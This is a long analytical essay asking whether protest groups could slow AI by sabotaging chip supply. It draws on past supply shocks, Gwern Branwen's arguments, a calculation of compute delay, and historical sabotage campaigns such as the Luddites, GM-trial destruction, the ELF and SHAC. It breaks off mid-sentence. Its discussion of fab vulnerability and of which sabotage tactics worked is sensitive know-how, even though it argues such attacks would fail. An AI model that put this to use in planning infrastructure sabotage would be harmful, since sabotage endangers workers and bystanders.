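In 1993, an explosion at a resin plant killed one person and injured three. The plant had made more than half of the world's supply of the resin, which is used in chips (Los Angeles Times, *Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory*, 1993). Distributors were soon asking $65 to $72 for a memory module that had cost $33 at the start of the previous week. Tech Monitor called this panic, because other resin suppliers had been running well below capacity and chipmakers had resin in their warehouses.

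Twenty years later, the memory analyst Jim Handy wrote in StorageNewsletter that the industry had identified plenty of alternatives within a week. Memory chips stayed scarce until the end of 1995, but Handy attributed how long the shortage lasted to other causes. He wrote that the accident made an existing mild shortage severe.

But identifying an alternative is easier than getting enough of it. About a month after the explosion, Sumitomo was still having trouble finding a new source, according to Tech Monitor. Trio-Tech, a company that tests chips, blamed the resin shortage for a 5% fall in quarterly revenue. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trio-Tech's Earnings Dip Tied to Epoxy Shortage*, Trio-Tech's customers could not make their usual number of parts. Handy also says that the accident removed over 90% of supply, but reports from 1993 put the loss at 50% to 60%, so his recollection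 of other details may be unreliable too.

Even so, the worst fears did not come true. Tech Monitor reported that rival manufacturers in Japan and Taiwan raised their output. Sumitomo, which had first expected to need at least six months, got a less damaged production line working again. Late in the year, the US chip industry's trade association said the restart would prevent a shortage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*.

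### Leading-edge chips

The evidence on how leading-edge chip production recovers from stoppages without serious damage is direct and fairly reassuring. TSMC earned 65% of its wafer revenue from processes of the 7-nanometre generation or newer in the quarter before the April 2024 earthquake, so its account of that recovery is largely about advanced fabs. The Texas and Kumamoto cases are less relevant because they mostly involved older kinds of chip.

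TSMC may find it harder to make up lost output now than it did after the two Taiwan earthquakes. Both came when phone sales were seasonally weak, which probably left some room on its production lines. By mid-2026 its 3- and 5-nanometre lines were full. The machines might still restart within three days, but a full line would have no spare capacity to replace the scrapped wafers. TSMC can gain some flexibility by converting machines from one chip generation to another, and in 2024 it was already planning to use some 5-nanometre machines for 3-nanometre chips.

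None of these cases destroyed a leading-edge fab, so any claim about such a loss is an extrapolation. The resin accident is probably too optimistic a guide, because rival suppliers in 1993 had spare capacity and sold a similar product, whereas chip designers cannot switch foundries quickly. The Thai floods are a better guide to the shortage, since they removed specialised capacity that other producers could not replace at once. Volume took nearly a year to return after the floods, and a badly damaged fab could take longer.

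The floods are a poor guide to what would happen after a disaster at a leading-edge chip factory. Hard-drive makers were merging and losing some of their market to other devices, so they had limited reason to build more factories than they had before the floods. Leading-edge chipmakers are expanding quickly. TSMC's capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was well above the $28 billion to $32 billion it had budgeted for all of 2024. With demand that strong, a company that lost a fab would have good reason to rebuild, and its competitors would have good reason to expand. Growth would probably resume once the capacity returned, though customers would never get most of the chips they had missed in the meantime.

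## Could a protest group delay AI by disrupting chip supply?

A protest group could probably delay AI by days or weeks at most, even if it did a great deal of damage. The world's stock of AI compute more than doubles every year, so losing a twentieth of it would set the total back by about three weeks. A delay of a year or more would require a lasting fall in production, which a government or a war could cause.

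In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012, later revised), Gwern Branwen similarly argues that states could slow the chip industry but small groups could not. Some early readers took the essay for a call to terrorism, so he rewrote its summary to make clear that terrorism would not work.

### Branwen's argument about states

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Branwen uses the term more loosely, for the steady fall in the price of computing. His argument has four steps:

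1. The pace of hardware progress affects which software people can create, especially AI.
2. A few companies make most of the world's chips, in a small number of very large fabs.
3. Those fabs are vulnerable to states, though not to small groups.
4. States can therefore slow computing by acting on the fabs, for example through regulation.

Branwen was mainly interested in brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Estimates of the computing power this would need ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ calculations a second. He expected slower hardware to delay emulation more than AI designed from scratch, which might need less computing power and more insight. He did not try to show that anyone should slow computing, and he warned that slower economic growth causes deaths. Companies have since built AI from scratch with enormous amounts of hardware, so slower chips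 would now delay that kind of AI too.

Branwen argues that Moore's law lasting for more than 60 years is weak evidence that it can't be stopped, because nobody has seriously tried to stop it. Governments subsidised chip research throughout that time, and the main chipmaking countries had no major wars at home. The argument is fair, but the lack of serious attempts also means that nobody knows how well a government's attempt would work.

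Branwen thinks economies of scale would prevent chipmakers from responding to pressure on large fabs by switching to many small ones. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and the head of GlobalFoundries estimated in 2017 that one for 5-nanometre chips would cost $14 billion to $18 billion. Small plants could not match the prices of such a fab, so breaking up the industry would still slow computing by making chips more expensive. Branwen also doubts that anyone could build a competitive fab in secret, given its size and its use of power and water.

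A state has laws, money and armed forces, and it can keep up pressure on chip supply for decades. But it may not want to. The United States, Japan and the European Union are all paying chipmakers to expand.

### His reasons for thinking small groups would fail

Branwen's argument about security is mostly that it costs little compared with a fab. If a company built a fab for $20 billion and spent $40 million a year guarding it, five years of security would add only 1% to the construction cost. He also expects the first serious attack on any fab to make every other owner spend more, much as airline passengers stopped cooperating with hijackers after September 11. He concedes that new weapons might favour small groups, but suspects that defenders would gain about as much.

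Even if protection is cheap, some attempts could succeed. But owners would learn from each attempt, so a group that succeeded once would find it harder to succeed again.

Branwen also thinks that violent groups are bad at getting things done. They change their ideology, refuse compromises, provoke a backlash and achieve their aims in only a few percent of cases. Many members seem to join more for companionship than for the cause. This success rate may mostly reflect political victories, such as a change of government policy, and a group could do physical damage without winning any. But a long campaign of damage would take secrecy, skill and discipline, which he thinks such groups rarely have.

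Part of his case rests on what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 100 people privately consider a harmful act, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding that it is worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The person who acts is likely to be the one who misjudged most badly, so anyone who is alone in favouring violence has good reason to doubt their own judgement. Because one person can act without the others' agreement, a movement also has reason to expect that somebody will eventually try, even if almost all its members are opposed.

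Branwen's view of potential recruits is more out of date. He thought few people would worry about AI until someone had built a dangerous system, and that those who did worry were poor at organising. But by 2026 hundreds of people were marching in London about AI. The main protest groups forbid violence, but the number of people who might ignore that rule has presumably grown with the movement.

Branwen also argues that the industry would recover by rebuilding elsewhere and getting more out of its surviving fabs. Governments would cooperate to suppress an international group, as they did with al-Qaeda, so the group could damage facilities in one region at best. He writes that such damage would delay progress by years, not decades.

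That is a weak answer to someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years, since such a person wants a delay of years. But Branwen is describing damage across a whole country and its neighbours, and his points about security and organisation imply that a small group could not do that much damage. Chipmakers have also recovered from most accidents and disasters within weeks.

He is optimistic about rebuilding, but elsewhere he doubts that a foundry could survive losing one or two fabs. That doubt was more reasonable when he wrote. TSMC's revenue was $14 billion in all of 2010, and it is now far more than that in a single quarter. Investors also decide whether to build a fab based on expected profits, not past losses. A shortage raises chip prices, so it can make a replacement fab more attractive even if the original owner has gone bankrupt.

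Finally, Branwen says that a violent group could not offer its members any visible success. If it succeeded, chips would improve slightly less than they otherwise would have, and nobody could see the difference. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales support him, since they are too uncertain to reveal a loss of a few percent.

People do join campaigns to prevent things, such as PauseAI. But an open campaign can measure its progress in signatures, marches and new laws, while a clandestine group has little to measure except damage and arrests. Some people may find damage satisfying in itself, so Branwen's point better explains why such a group might not last than why nobody would start one.

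### Calculating the delay

The delay from a loss of chips depends on how fast the total is growing. Suppose the world's installed compute doubles every *D* months and a fraction *L* of it disappears once. The remaining compute, 1 − *L* of the original, has to double log₂(1/(1 − *L*)) times to get back to where it was. Each doubling takes *D* months, so

delay ≤ *D* × log₂(1 / (1 − *L*)).

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, found that the computing power of AI chips had grown 2.6-fold in a year. That gives

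*D* = 12 / log₂(2.6) ≈ 8.7 months.

Losing a fifth of all AI compute would cause a delay of at most 8.7 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 2.8 months. Losing 5% would cause a delay of at most 20 days. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite an Epoch estimate that data centres held about 20 million AI chips in mid-2026, so even a 5% loss would mean losing about a million chips.

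Other estimates of *D* give similar answers. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the doubling time at seven months, based on growth since 2022, which would shorten the delay caused by a 20% loss to 2.3 months. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* uses the computing power that companies add each quarter instead of the total, but the two double at the same rate when growth is steady.

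The formula gives an upper limit because it treats the loss as a permanent percentage. If a million chips disappear but the fabs are unharmed, companies go on making as many new chips as before. The gap stays at a million chips while the total keeps growing, so the gap matters less and less. After *t* months, the remaining delay is

*D* × log₂(1 + *L* / 2^(*t*/*D*)).

| Share of compute lost | Longest possible delay | Delay a year later, with production unharmed |
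|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 1.5 days |
| 5% | 20 days | 7 days |
| 20% | 2.8 months | 28 days |
| 50% | 8.7 months | 2.2 months |

Lost production translates into a delay in much the same way. If every company stopped making AI chips for a month and then resumed at the same rate of growth, the total number of chips produced would be a month behind. If a company that makes a tenth of the supply stopped for a month, the total would be about three days behind. Most recorded stoppages in the chip industry were shorter than a month.

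Slower growth has a much larger effect, because the delay keeps increasing. If growth fell permanently from 2.6-fold to 2-fold a year, the doubling time would rise from 8.7 to 12 months, adding 3.3 months of delay with each doubling. Compute would take 40 months to grow tenfold, instead of 29.

Growth in AI computing power has already slowed without any sabotage. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The doubling time for these additions rose from under five months to about nine. Few companies could have sustained the 2023 pace, but the slowdown shows that the rate of investment matters much more than any single loss.

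### Who would go short of chips

Destroying uninstalled chips doesn't affect those already in use. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, although people disagree about how long, and that retirements probably have little effect on the total number in use. A complete halt in production would therefore stop that total from growing, but AI companies could keep training and running models on the chips they had.

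They could also outbid other buyers for whatever chips remained, as the memory shortage of 2026 showed. Memory makers had moved production towards high-bandwidth memory for accelerators, which left less ordinary memory for everyone else. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers so it could supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. Phone and personal computer makers faced much higher costs.

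AI companies paid more for memory too, and by May 2026 it had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But they kept buying, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of the year than in the second. Accelerators and phone chips also compete for foundry capacity, so a processor shortage might well follow the same pattern.

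Some AI companies would suffer more than others. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their share was 25% and a fifth of all compute were lost, the three companies could keep their original amount by raising their share of the remainder to 31%.

Large AI companies have been gaining a larger share of the world's computing power even without a shortage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. Five large operators of data centres, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, owned about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024 (Epoch AI's figures). These companies can pay high prices and often have long-term supply agreements, so in a shortage,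 universities and small companies, including some that study AI safety, would probably lose access before they did.

The other 70–80% of AI compute is already in use, however, and its owners would want compensation for giving it up. Leading developers might have to spend research money on chips or take computing power away from their paying customers. A shortage would hurt them even if they never had to cancel a training run.

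Ordinary users would notice a chip shortage in the price and quality of AI services. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) predicts that if demand outgrew supply for ordinary commercial reasons, customers who needed the strongest models would pay more for them, while everyday users would move to smaller and cheaper models. A shortage due to sabotage would probably have similar effects, so many of the people it harmed would have no say in how fast companies develop AI.

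### Better algorithms and better chips

AI companies also learn to do more with each chip. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. If that continues while compute doubles every 8.7 months, the two together double a company's effective compute every

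1 / (1/8.7 + 1/8) ≈ 4.2 months.

With this shorter doubling time, a 20% loss of chips would delay effective compute by at most 1.3 months instead of 2.8. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the performance level.

But researchers also need chips to test new algorithms, so a shortage would slow some of the progress that is supposed to make up for it. It might also push companies to look harder for ways to use fewer chips. The delay from a 20% loss is probably between the two figures, although nobody has measured how these effects balance.

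Newer chips have a similar effect when companies run models instead of training them. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports Epoch's estimate that the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they depend heavily on memory and on connections between chips. Epoch calculates that one Nvidia GB300 chip can handle eight times as much of this work as the older H200. A company that replaced a lost H200 with a GB300 would therefore have more capacity than before.

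If capacity for agents kept growing at that rate, it would double every 5.5 months, and a 20% loss would delay it by at most 1.8 months. But Epoch expects growth to slow, because Nvidia's next generation should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2. When Epoch checked its method on a real model, the GB300 also delivered only about half the calculated output.

### If compute is the main limit

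Many people in the AI industry think that computing power largely determines how fast AI improves. They base this on scaling laws, the finding that models tend to improve predictably as developers train them with more compute and data. Satariano and colleagues write that a jump in computing power drove each major advance in AI, and industry leaders told them that the companies with the most computing power would build the most advanced systems.

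The growth of training runs supports this view. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The largest runs have therefore taken a rising share of the total. That share cannot keep rising indefinitely, so the overall supply of chips should matter more to the leading developers over time.

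Demand for running models is also growing quickly. Epoch AI measures it in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The number of tokens providers process has been growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips could process has been growing about 3.4-fold. Epoch calls its comparison highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models are. But if demand is outgrowing supply, AI companies have little spare capacity to absorb a loss of chip supply.

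Even if all of this is true, a one-off loss need not be much more effective, because the delay formula already assumes that only compute matters. Under that assumption, a 5% loss delays AI by up to 20 days. The delay is shorter if algorithms can partly make up for missing chips. The argument does show that a large and lasting fall in production could slow AI considerably.

### What a war over Taiwan would do

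A war over Taiwan is the most widely discussed way chip supply could be disrupted. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade body, estimated in 2021 that other countries would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace Taiwan's foundries. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of its annual output.

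Neither of these is an estimate for AI, but the three-year figure allows a rough calculation. Suppose Taiwan produces 90% of the world's new AI compute, its production stops for three years, and production elsewhere keeps growing at the present rate. Total compute would grow about 17.6-fold without a war, but only about 2.7-fold with one. It would otherwise have reached that level after a year, so the world's AI hardware would be about two years behind. If Taiwan's share were 80%, the delay would be about a year and a half.

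The real delay could be longer. Much of the expertise in leading-edge manufacturing belongs to engineers in Taiwan, and even experienced people can take a long time to get a good yield from a new fab. Some chip specialists have guessed that the setback would last a decade or more. A worldwide recession would also leave companies with less money for data centres.

There are also reasons to expect a shorter delay. TSMC now makes Nvidia accelerators in the United States, which it did not do in 2021, and Intel and Samsung both have newest-generation manufacturing processes. AI companies would probably take much of the remaining production that would otherwise go to phone makers and other buyers. Algorithms would keep improving, although perhaps more slowly.

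Governments would probably ration the remaining chips. A country at war, or preparing for one, would have strong reasons to reserve them for its armed forces and intelligence agencies, including for their work on AI. The disruption might then delay military AI much less than one would expect from the drop in total compute.

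## Has sabotage ever slowed a technology?

Sabotage has slowed technologies in particular places, sometimes for years, but none of the five cases compared here shows it stopping a technology that buyers badly wanted. The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from threshing machines in southern England and field trials of genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe. Other pressures also slowed both, so nobody knows how much of the slowdown the saboteurs caused.

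| Case | What the saboteurs wanted | Scale | Did adoption slow? | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, England, 1811–1816 | Better pay and terms of work | The government sent 12,000 troops | Little sign of it | Hangings and transportation |
| Captain Swing riots, England, 1830–1832 | Winter work and higher wages | Over 3,000 riots | Probably, in the areas affected | 252 death sentences, mostly commuted |
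| CLODO, France, early 1980s | An end to computers as tools of control | At least eight attacks or attempts | No sign of it | No known convictions |
| GM crop trials, Europe, since the late 1990s | No GM crops in fields or food | Over 70 attacks on public research by 2010 | Yes, trials became much rarer | Some prison terms, some acquittals |
| Earth Liberation Front, US, mainly 1996–2005 | Protection of wildlife and wild land | Over 1,100 acts, with an allied group | No sign of it | Three to thirteen years in prison for ten people |

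### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines, and many of them were not the opponents of technology that their name now suggests. The historian Eric Hobsbawm argued in *The machine breakers* (1952) that the Luddites of the East Midlands attacked old and new machines alike to force employers to make concessions on wages. He called the tactic "collective bargaining by riot". Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799, so workers had few lawful ways to bargain. According to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, the Luddites also demanded lower prices, minimum wages and a limit on hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship.

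The British government sent more soldiers against the Luddites than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in Portugal and Spain in 1808. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813 for crimes connected with the unrest.

The East Midlands Luddites were not trying to keep out a new machine, so their defeat is little evidence of whether sabotage can do so. Hobsbawm's best example of delay in the textile trades is slightly earlier. In 1802 the shearmen of Wiltshire, who finished woollen cloth by hand, attacked mills and employers' property. Petitioners in 1816 recalled that the town of Trowbridge had no finishing machines during the war with France, but complained that their number was now growing daily. The shearmen may therefore have gained more than a decade in one district. They were highly skilled and well organised,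 and Hobsbawm thought they held out longer than others because they controlled who could work in the trade.

Most workers resisted too late. Employers usually brought in machines when jobs were plentiful and few people objected. By the time a slump came, the machines were running and other workers had learned to use them.

### Threshing machines

Farm labourers threshed grain by hand through the winter to loosen it from its husks, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times, which left threshing work for far fewer people.

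Riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) reports that rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of that year alone. They also demanded higher wages and sent farmers threatening letters signed with the name of a mythical Captain Swing. The standard history, *Captain Swing* (Hobsbawm and Rudé, 1969), puts the damage at about £120,000. Bristol Radical History Group's *Tolpuddle and Swing* calls that estimate conservative.

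Caprettini and Voth found riots in 26.1% of parishes with known threshing machines but only 13.6% of those without. Some economic historians doubt that machines had much to do with the riots, and point instead to Irish migrant labour or the administration of poor relief. To test whether machines were a cause, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only on wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots, although they had been no more riotous before 1830. This is good evidence that machines caused unrest, but it doesn't show whether the unrest then kept machines out.

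Hobsbawm thought it did. He judged the labourers' campaign the most effective of all the machine-breaking he studied, because threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". Voth and Caprettini (2017), in *Rage Against the Machines*, a discussion paper they revised in 2019, tried to measure the effect. They counted threshing and mowing machines in newspaper advertisements from 1832 to 1853. A parish at an average distance from a riot adopted 42% more of these machines than a parish where rioting had occurred. Turned round, the affected parish adopted

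1 − 1/1.42 ≈ 30%

fewer. The more distant parish was also home to a third more inventors with patents in the decade after the riots.

Those are large effects, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence on what caused the riots. The two economists left the result out of the version they published in 2020. Most machines also never appeared in advertisements. Rioters are known to have attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had ever produced an advertisement that mentioned one. If nervous farmers kept their machines but stopped advertising them, the count would exaggerate the decline. Comparing parishes also cannot show how many machines England as a whole would have had without the riots.

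Southern farmers were slow to buy threshing machines long before anyone attacked the machines. According to Macdonald's *The Progress of the Early Threshing Machine*, the machine spread quickly through Scotland and north-east England from the 1780s, but slowly in the south-east. One writer of the time said that none of Norfolk's great corn farmers owned one. A machine typically cost £100 to £150, at a time when £10 or £15 was an exorbitant price for a plough or a cart.

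Labour was cheap in the south, and each parish had to support its own poor. A farmer who replaced his threshers with a machine might save their wages but pay more tax to feed them. The historian E. J. T. Collins notes that some parishes even paid farmers to go on threshing by hand. After the 1830 riots, many farmers stopped using their machines to placate the labourers, or because their landlords told them to. Machines spread faster after 1835, as farms needed more workers, and especially after 1850, as people left the countryside. Collins adds that the riots still influenced employers in the 1860s, when many threshed their wheat by machine but their barley by hand to avoid putting too many people out of work at once.

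Some owners partly sympathized with the rioters. A magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported that farmers were leaving machines out for the crowd to destroy. Other magistrates advised farmers to give the machines up, until Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, reminded them that the law protected machines like any other property. Hobsbawm concluded that nobody could separate what the rioters achieved from what employers wanted anyway. Most likely, the riots made farmers give up, for some years, a machine that many were not sure was worth having.

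Courts sentenced 252 people to death for the riots. The authorities hanged 19 of them and shipped nearly 500 rioters to Australia. The labourers' wage increases soon disappeared.

### Field trials of GM crops

Before a company can sell a GM crop, scientists usually have to test it on small outdoor plots to see how it performs and whether it harms wildlife. From the late 1990s, European opponents of GM farming destroyed many of these trials. ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010) reports that Marcel Kuntz, a French plant biologist, had listed more than 70 attacks on academic or government research in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland. Most of the trials were meant to test safety.

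The attacks seem to have been frequent enough to matter. In France, people disrupted 19 trials in the summer of 2003, and 1,500 researchers signed a petition for protection, according to Times Higher Education's *French researchers call for an end to GM crop sabotage* (2003). The British charity Sense About Science later surveyed ten research institutes. Times Higher Education reported that scientists had to write off the research in 90% of the attacks on small trials, including a study of drought resistance for African crops. There were another 52 incidents at the British government's own large trials.

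Germany's figures are the most striking. The number of field trials fell from 80 in 2007 to 16 a few years later, a drop of 80%, and people destroyed at least six of the remaining 16 in a single season, according to Farming Monthly. German research institutions blamed the destruction for the decline. Many trials need several seasons, so even a moderate yearly risk builds up. If a three-year trial faced the same risk every year, its chance of finishing intact would be

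(10/16)³ ≈ 24%.

Few scientists would start a project with those odds, but an attack does not always ruin a trial. GMWatch's *More attacks on coexistence trial field* reports that researchers at the University of Giessen still got usable results from part of a damaged barley trial and carried on the next year.

European governments were turning against GM crops over the same years. In 1997 the French prime minister, Alain Juppé, refused to let farmers grow a GM maize that the government's expert commission had supported (Kuntz, 2020). The European Union approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004. In April 2009, in the middle of the steepest fall in German trials, Germany banned the only GM maize its farmers were growing. By then European supermarkets had kept GM ingredients off their shelves for a decade. A company that expects neither approval nor customers has little reason to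 run a trial, even if nobody attacks it.

Sabotage probably had more effect on public research than on commercial farming. A single attack could destroy years of work at a university with one small plot and one grant, while a seed company could move elsewhere. In 2012 the German company BASF announced it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States because many European consumers, farmers and politicians rejected the technology. Switzerland set up a secure trial site to protect research. The Swiss scientist Jörg Romeis and colleagues argued in *Plant biotechnology: research behind fences* that such sites could eventually reverse the decline in trials, according to *Fighting GM crop vandalism with a government-protected research site* (2013).

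The British government's trials suggest that destroying research can also deprive opponents of evidence. Scientists finished those trials despite the attacks and reported in 2003 that growing GM beet and oilseed rape was worse for farmland wildlife than growing the ordinary crops. The government then opposed growing either GM crop the way it had been grown in the trials.

Courts were fairly lenient with people who destroyed crops openly and explained why. An English jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists in 2000, although the French farmer José Bové went to prison in 2003. Attacks have continued. In May 2024, researchers in Italy planted gene-edited rice meant to resist a serious fungal disease, and vandals had destroyed it by June, according to Öko-Progressives Netzwerk's *Vandalism and destruction of agricultural research*. This time the European Commission was already seeking looser rules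 for many gene-edited plants, which it had proposed in 2023.

### Computers in France and development in the United States

The case closest to AI hardware also had the least visible effect. A French group called CLODO, the Committee for the Liquidation and Subversion of Computers, attacked computer companies in and around Toulouse in the early 1980s. It regarded computers as tools for surveillance and control, and some of the companies worked for the military. The French criminologist Xavier Raufer lists seven attacks or attempts in 1980, two of which failed, and another in January 1983. The writer Oliver Haynes says little is known about the group, which then vanished.

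Computers kept spreading through France. The state telephone service began giving households free Minitel terminals, which connected to online services, and several million were in use by 1990. A few of the targeted companies may have lost months of work, but their customers could buy from other suppliers, and the government wanted computing to expand.

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) and the allied Animal Liberation Front had many separate aims, and their members attacked property connected with logging, ski resorts, large cars, animal slaughter and genetic research. According to ABC News, the groups and their supporters counted more than 1,100 acts of arson and vandalism and said none had killed anyone. Estimates of the damage done by the main cell, based in Oregon, range from $40 million (ABC News) to roughly $48 million (EBSCO).

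Some sites did close. A horse slaughterhouse never reopened after an arson in 1997, which is as clear a success as the movement had. But other American plants kept slaughtering horses for another ten years, until state laws in Texas and Illinois closed the last of them in 2007. A Colorado ski resort rebuilt after an arson and went ahead with the expansion that the arsonists had wanted to stop.

### The American prosecutions and their effect on lawful groups

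The FBI called the radical environmental groups the country's leading domestic terrorism threat. Its Operation Backfire investigation of the Oregon cell ran from 1996 to 2005 and involved federal, state and local agencies, according to Markowitz Herbold's *Oregon's Historic Case of Eco-sabotage*. Prosecutors indicted 17 people. By August 2007 a federal court had sentenced ten of them to between three and thirteen years (OODA Loop). Another, Joe Dibee, stayed free for 12 years before Cuban authorities detained him and handed him over, according to Bunk's *How a Movement That Never Killed Anyone Became the FBI's No. 1*.

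Prosecutors asked the judge, Ann Aiken, to apply a "terrorism enhancement", a federal sentencing rule that steeply raises the recommended punishment and treats first offenders as if they had long criminal records. It applies to certain crimes, including arson, if the offender meant to influence a government by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against it. The Nation's *Patriot Act's Wide Net* says the court designated seven of the ten defendants as terrorists, while *Ten ELF/ALF Activists Sentenced* (2007), in Fifth Estate, a magazine sympathetic to the defendants, says eight received the enhancement. The Civil Liberties Defense Center told Fifth Estate that the government had never before sought it for property crimes that neither caused nor were intended to cause injury. CounterPunch's *Green Sabotage as "Terrorism"* (2007) quotes and attacks Aiken's statement that "we will not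 tolerate acts of violence to affect public debate".

The sentencing enhancement may not cover a fire meant only to hurt a private company. It would fit much better if someone damaged chips to make governments restrict AI, because the whole purpose would be to change government policy. Jessica Reznicek damaged an oil pipeline under construction, but the company finished it in 2017. In 2021 another judge applied the enhancement to her and sentenced her to eight years.

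Prosecutors did not need special laws in most cases against radical environmentalists and animal rights activists. The Intercept (2019) identified 70 federal prosecutions, 52 of which included no charges under anti-terrorism laws, although officials repeatedly called the defendants terrorists. Congress nonetheless passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in 2006, after the affected industries lobbied for it. The act increased penalties for damaging or threatening businesses that use animals and extended protection to people and companies connected with them.

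The act's effect on lawful groups is disputed. Five animal rights activists sued, saying that fear of prosecution had made them give up lawful protest. A federal appeals court dismissed their case in 2014, ruling that their fear was not reasonable because the act did not cover lawful protest. The ruling reassured protesters, but some had already stayed away from protests for years.

The evidence about police work is firmer. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed FBI investigations of groups that included Greenpeace and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals. He did not find that the FBI had chosen them for their political views, but he found that agents had opened some cases on weak grounds and kept some open too long. Agents had also classified some investigations of nonviolent civil disobedience as terrorism cases, which put people on a watchlist while the cases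 were open. Members of groups that had burned nothing were therefore affected too. The review cannot show how much of this the arsons caused, since the September 11 attacks had made the FBI more suspicious of everyone.

### Do AI chips share the conditions that helped saboteurs?

The labourers of 1830 and the crop destroyers attacked cheap things scattered across the countryside. Each owner also decided alone whether the new technology was worth the trouble. Suppose a threshing machine cost £120 and saved its owner £12 a year. A yearly risk of losing it above

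12/120 = 10%

would cancel the saving, and the farmer could go back to threshing by hand the same day.

AI hardware is worth far more to its owners than farm machines were to farmers in 1830. Suppose a company expects $1 billion worth of accelerators to earn $200 million a year after wear and running costs. It would keep buying until it thought the risk of losing them was above 20% a year. Data centres hold about 20 million AI chips, so a 20% risk across the industry would mean losing about four million chips a year. Fewer attacks might be enough to deter some buyers, because people can overestimate the danger, as farmers may have done in 1830. But a company with that much at stake would first spend part of its profit on security, which a farmer with one machine could not do. The company also has no older tool it could use to train a large AI model instead.

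Local sympathy is the condition that AI comes closest to sharing with the earlier cases. According to Hobsbawm, nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite. GMWatch's *GM trials face delay as crops destroyed* reports that communities, organic farmers or national groups opposed more than 30 of the British government's 104 large GM trials. Residents who fight new data centres may share some of that feeling, but opposing a data centre does not mean they would shelter someone who damaged one. The sympathy also concerns data centres much more than fabs.

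The comparison with AI chips is weakest on commercial demand. Southern English farmers were unsure about threshing machines, and European shoppers did not want GM food, but American farmers wanted GM seed and could legally plant it. Herbicide-tolerant soybeans grew from 17% of US soybean land in 1997 to 68% in 2001, while the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) was attacking genetic research there. The ELF carried out fewer such attacks than European activists did, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that demand and regulation decided the outcome more than sabotage did. AI chips are in very short supply in 2026, so demand for them is closer to the American case.

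Governments have not restricted chip production either, and those that restrict chip exports also subsidise new fabs. European opponents of GM crops could win by making Europe inhospitable to them, even if the crops then spread across the Americas. But a movement that wants to slow AI everywhere would gain little if chipmakers and data centre operators moved elsewhere, as BASF did.

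## What have attacks on suppliers and shipping achieved for campaigns?

Campaigns against suppliers have made target companies lose banks, insurers and sometimes whole sites, but have seldom closed the companies. Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing firm, and Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms maker, both kept operating through years of pressure. Suppliers dropped the target when they earned little from it and could leave at little expense. Chipmakers generally earn much more from their AI customers and would find it harder to drop them.

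### Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty

Huntingdon Life Sciences tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for other companies, at laboratories in England and the United States. In 1997 a British television documentary showed its staff hitting beagles. Customers left, and the firm was already in financial trouble when activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) in 1999 to close it.

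SHAC's founders had helped close two small businesses that bred dogs and cats for laboratories. Huntingdon was much larger, so they pressured the companies it depended on. Supporters demonstrated outside offices and homes, and some made threats or damaged property. In 2001 attackers beat Huntingdon's managing director outside his house.

Many suppliers left Huntingdon. In January 2001 the Royal Bank of Scotland refused to renew the company's loan of more than £20 million. Stephens, an American investment bank, took over the lending but pulled out a year later. The insurance broker Marsh stopped working for Huntingdon in 2002, and its auditor, Deloitte, resigned in 2003. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the company's listing on the morning that trading was due to start.

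A supplier in this position has a financial reason to leave when

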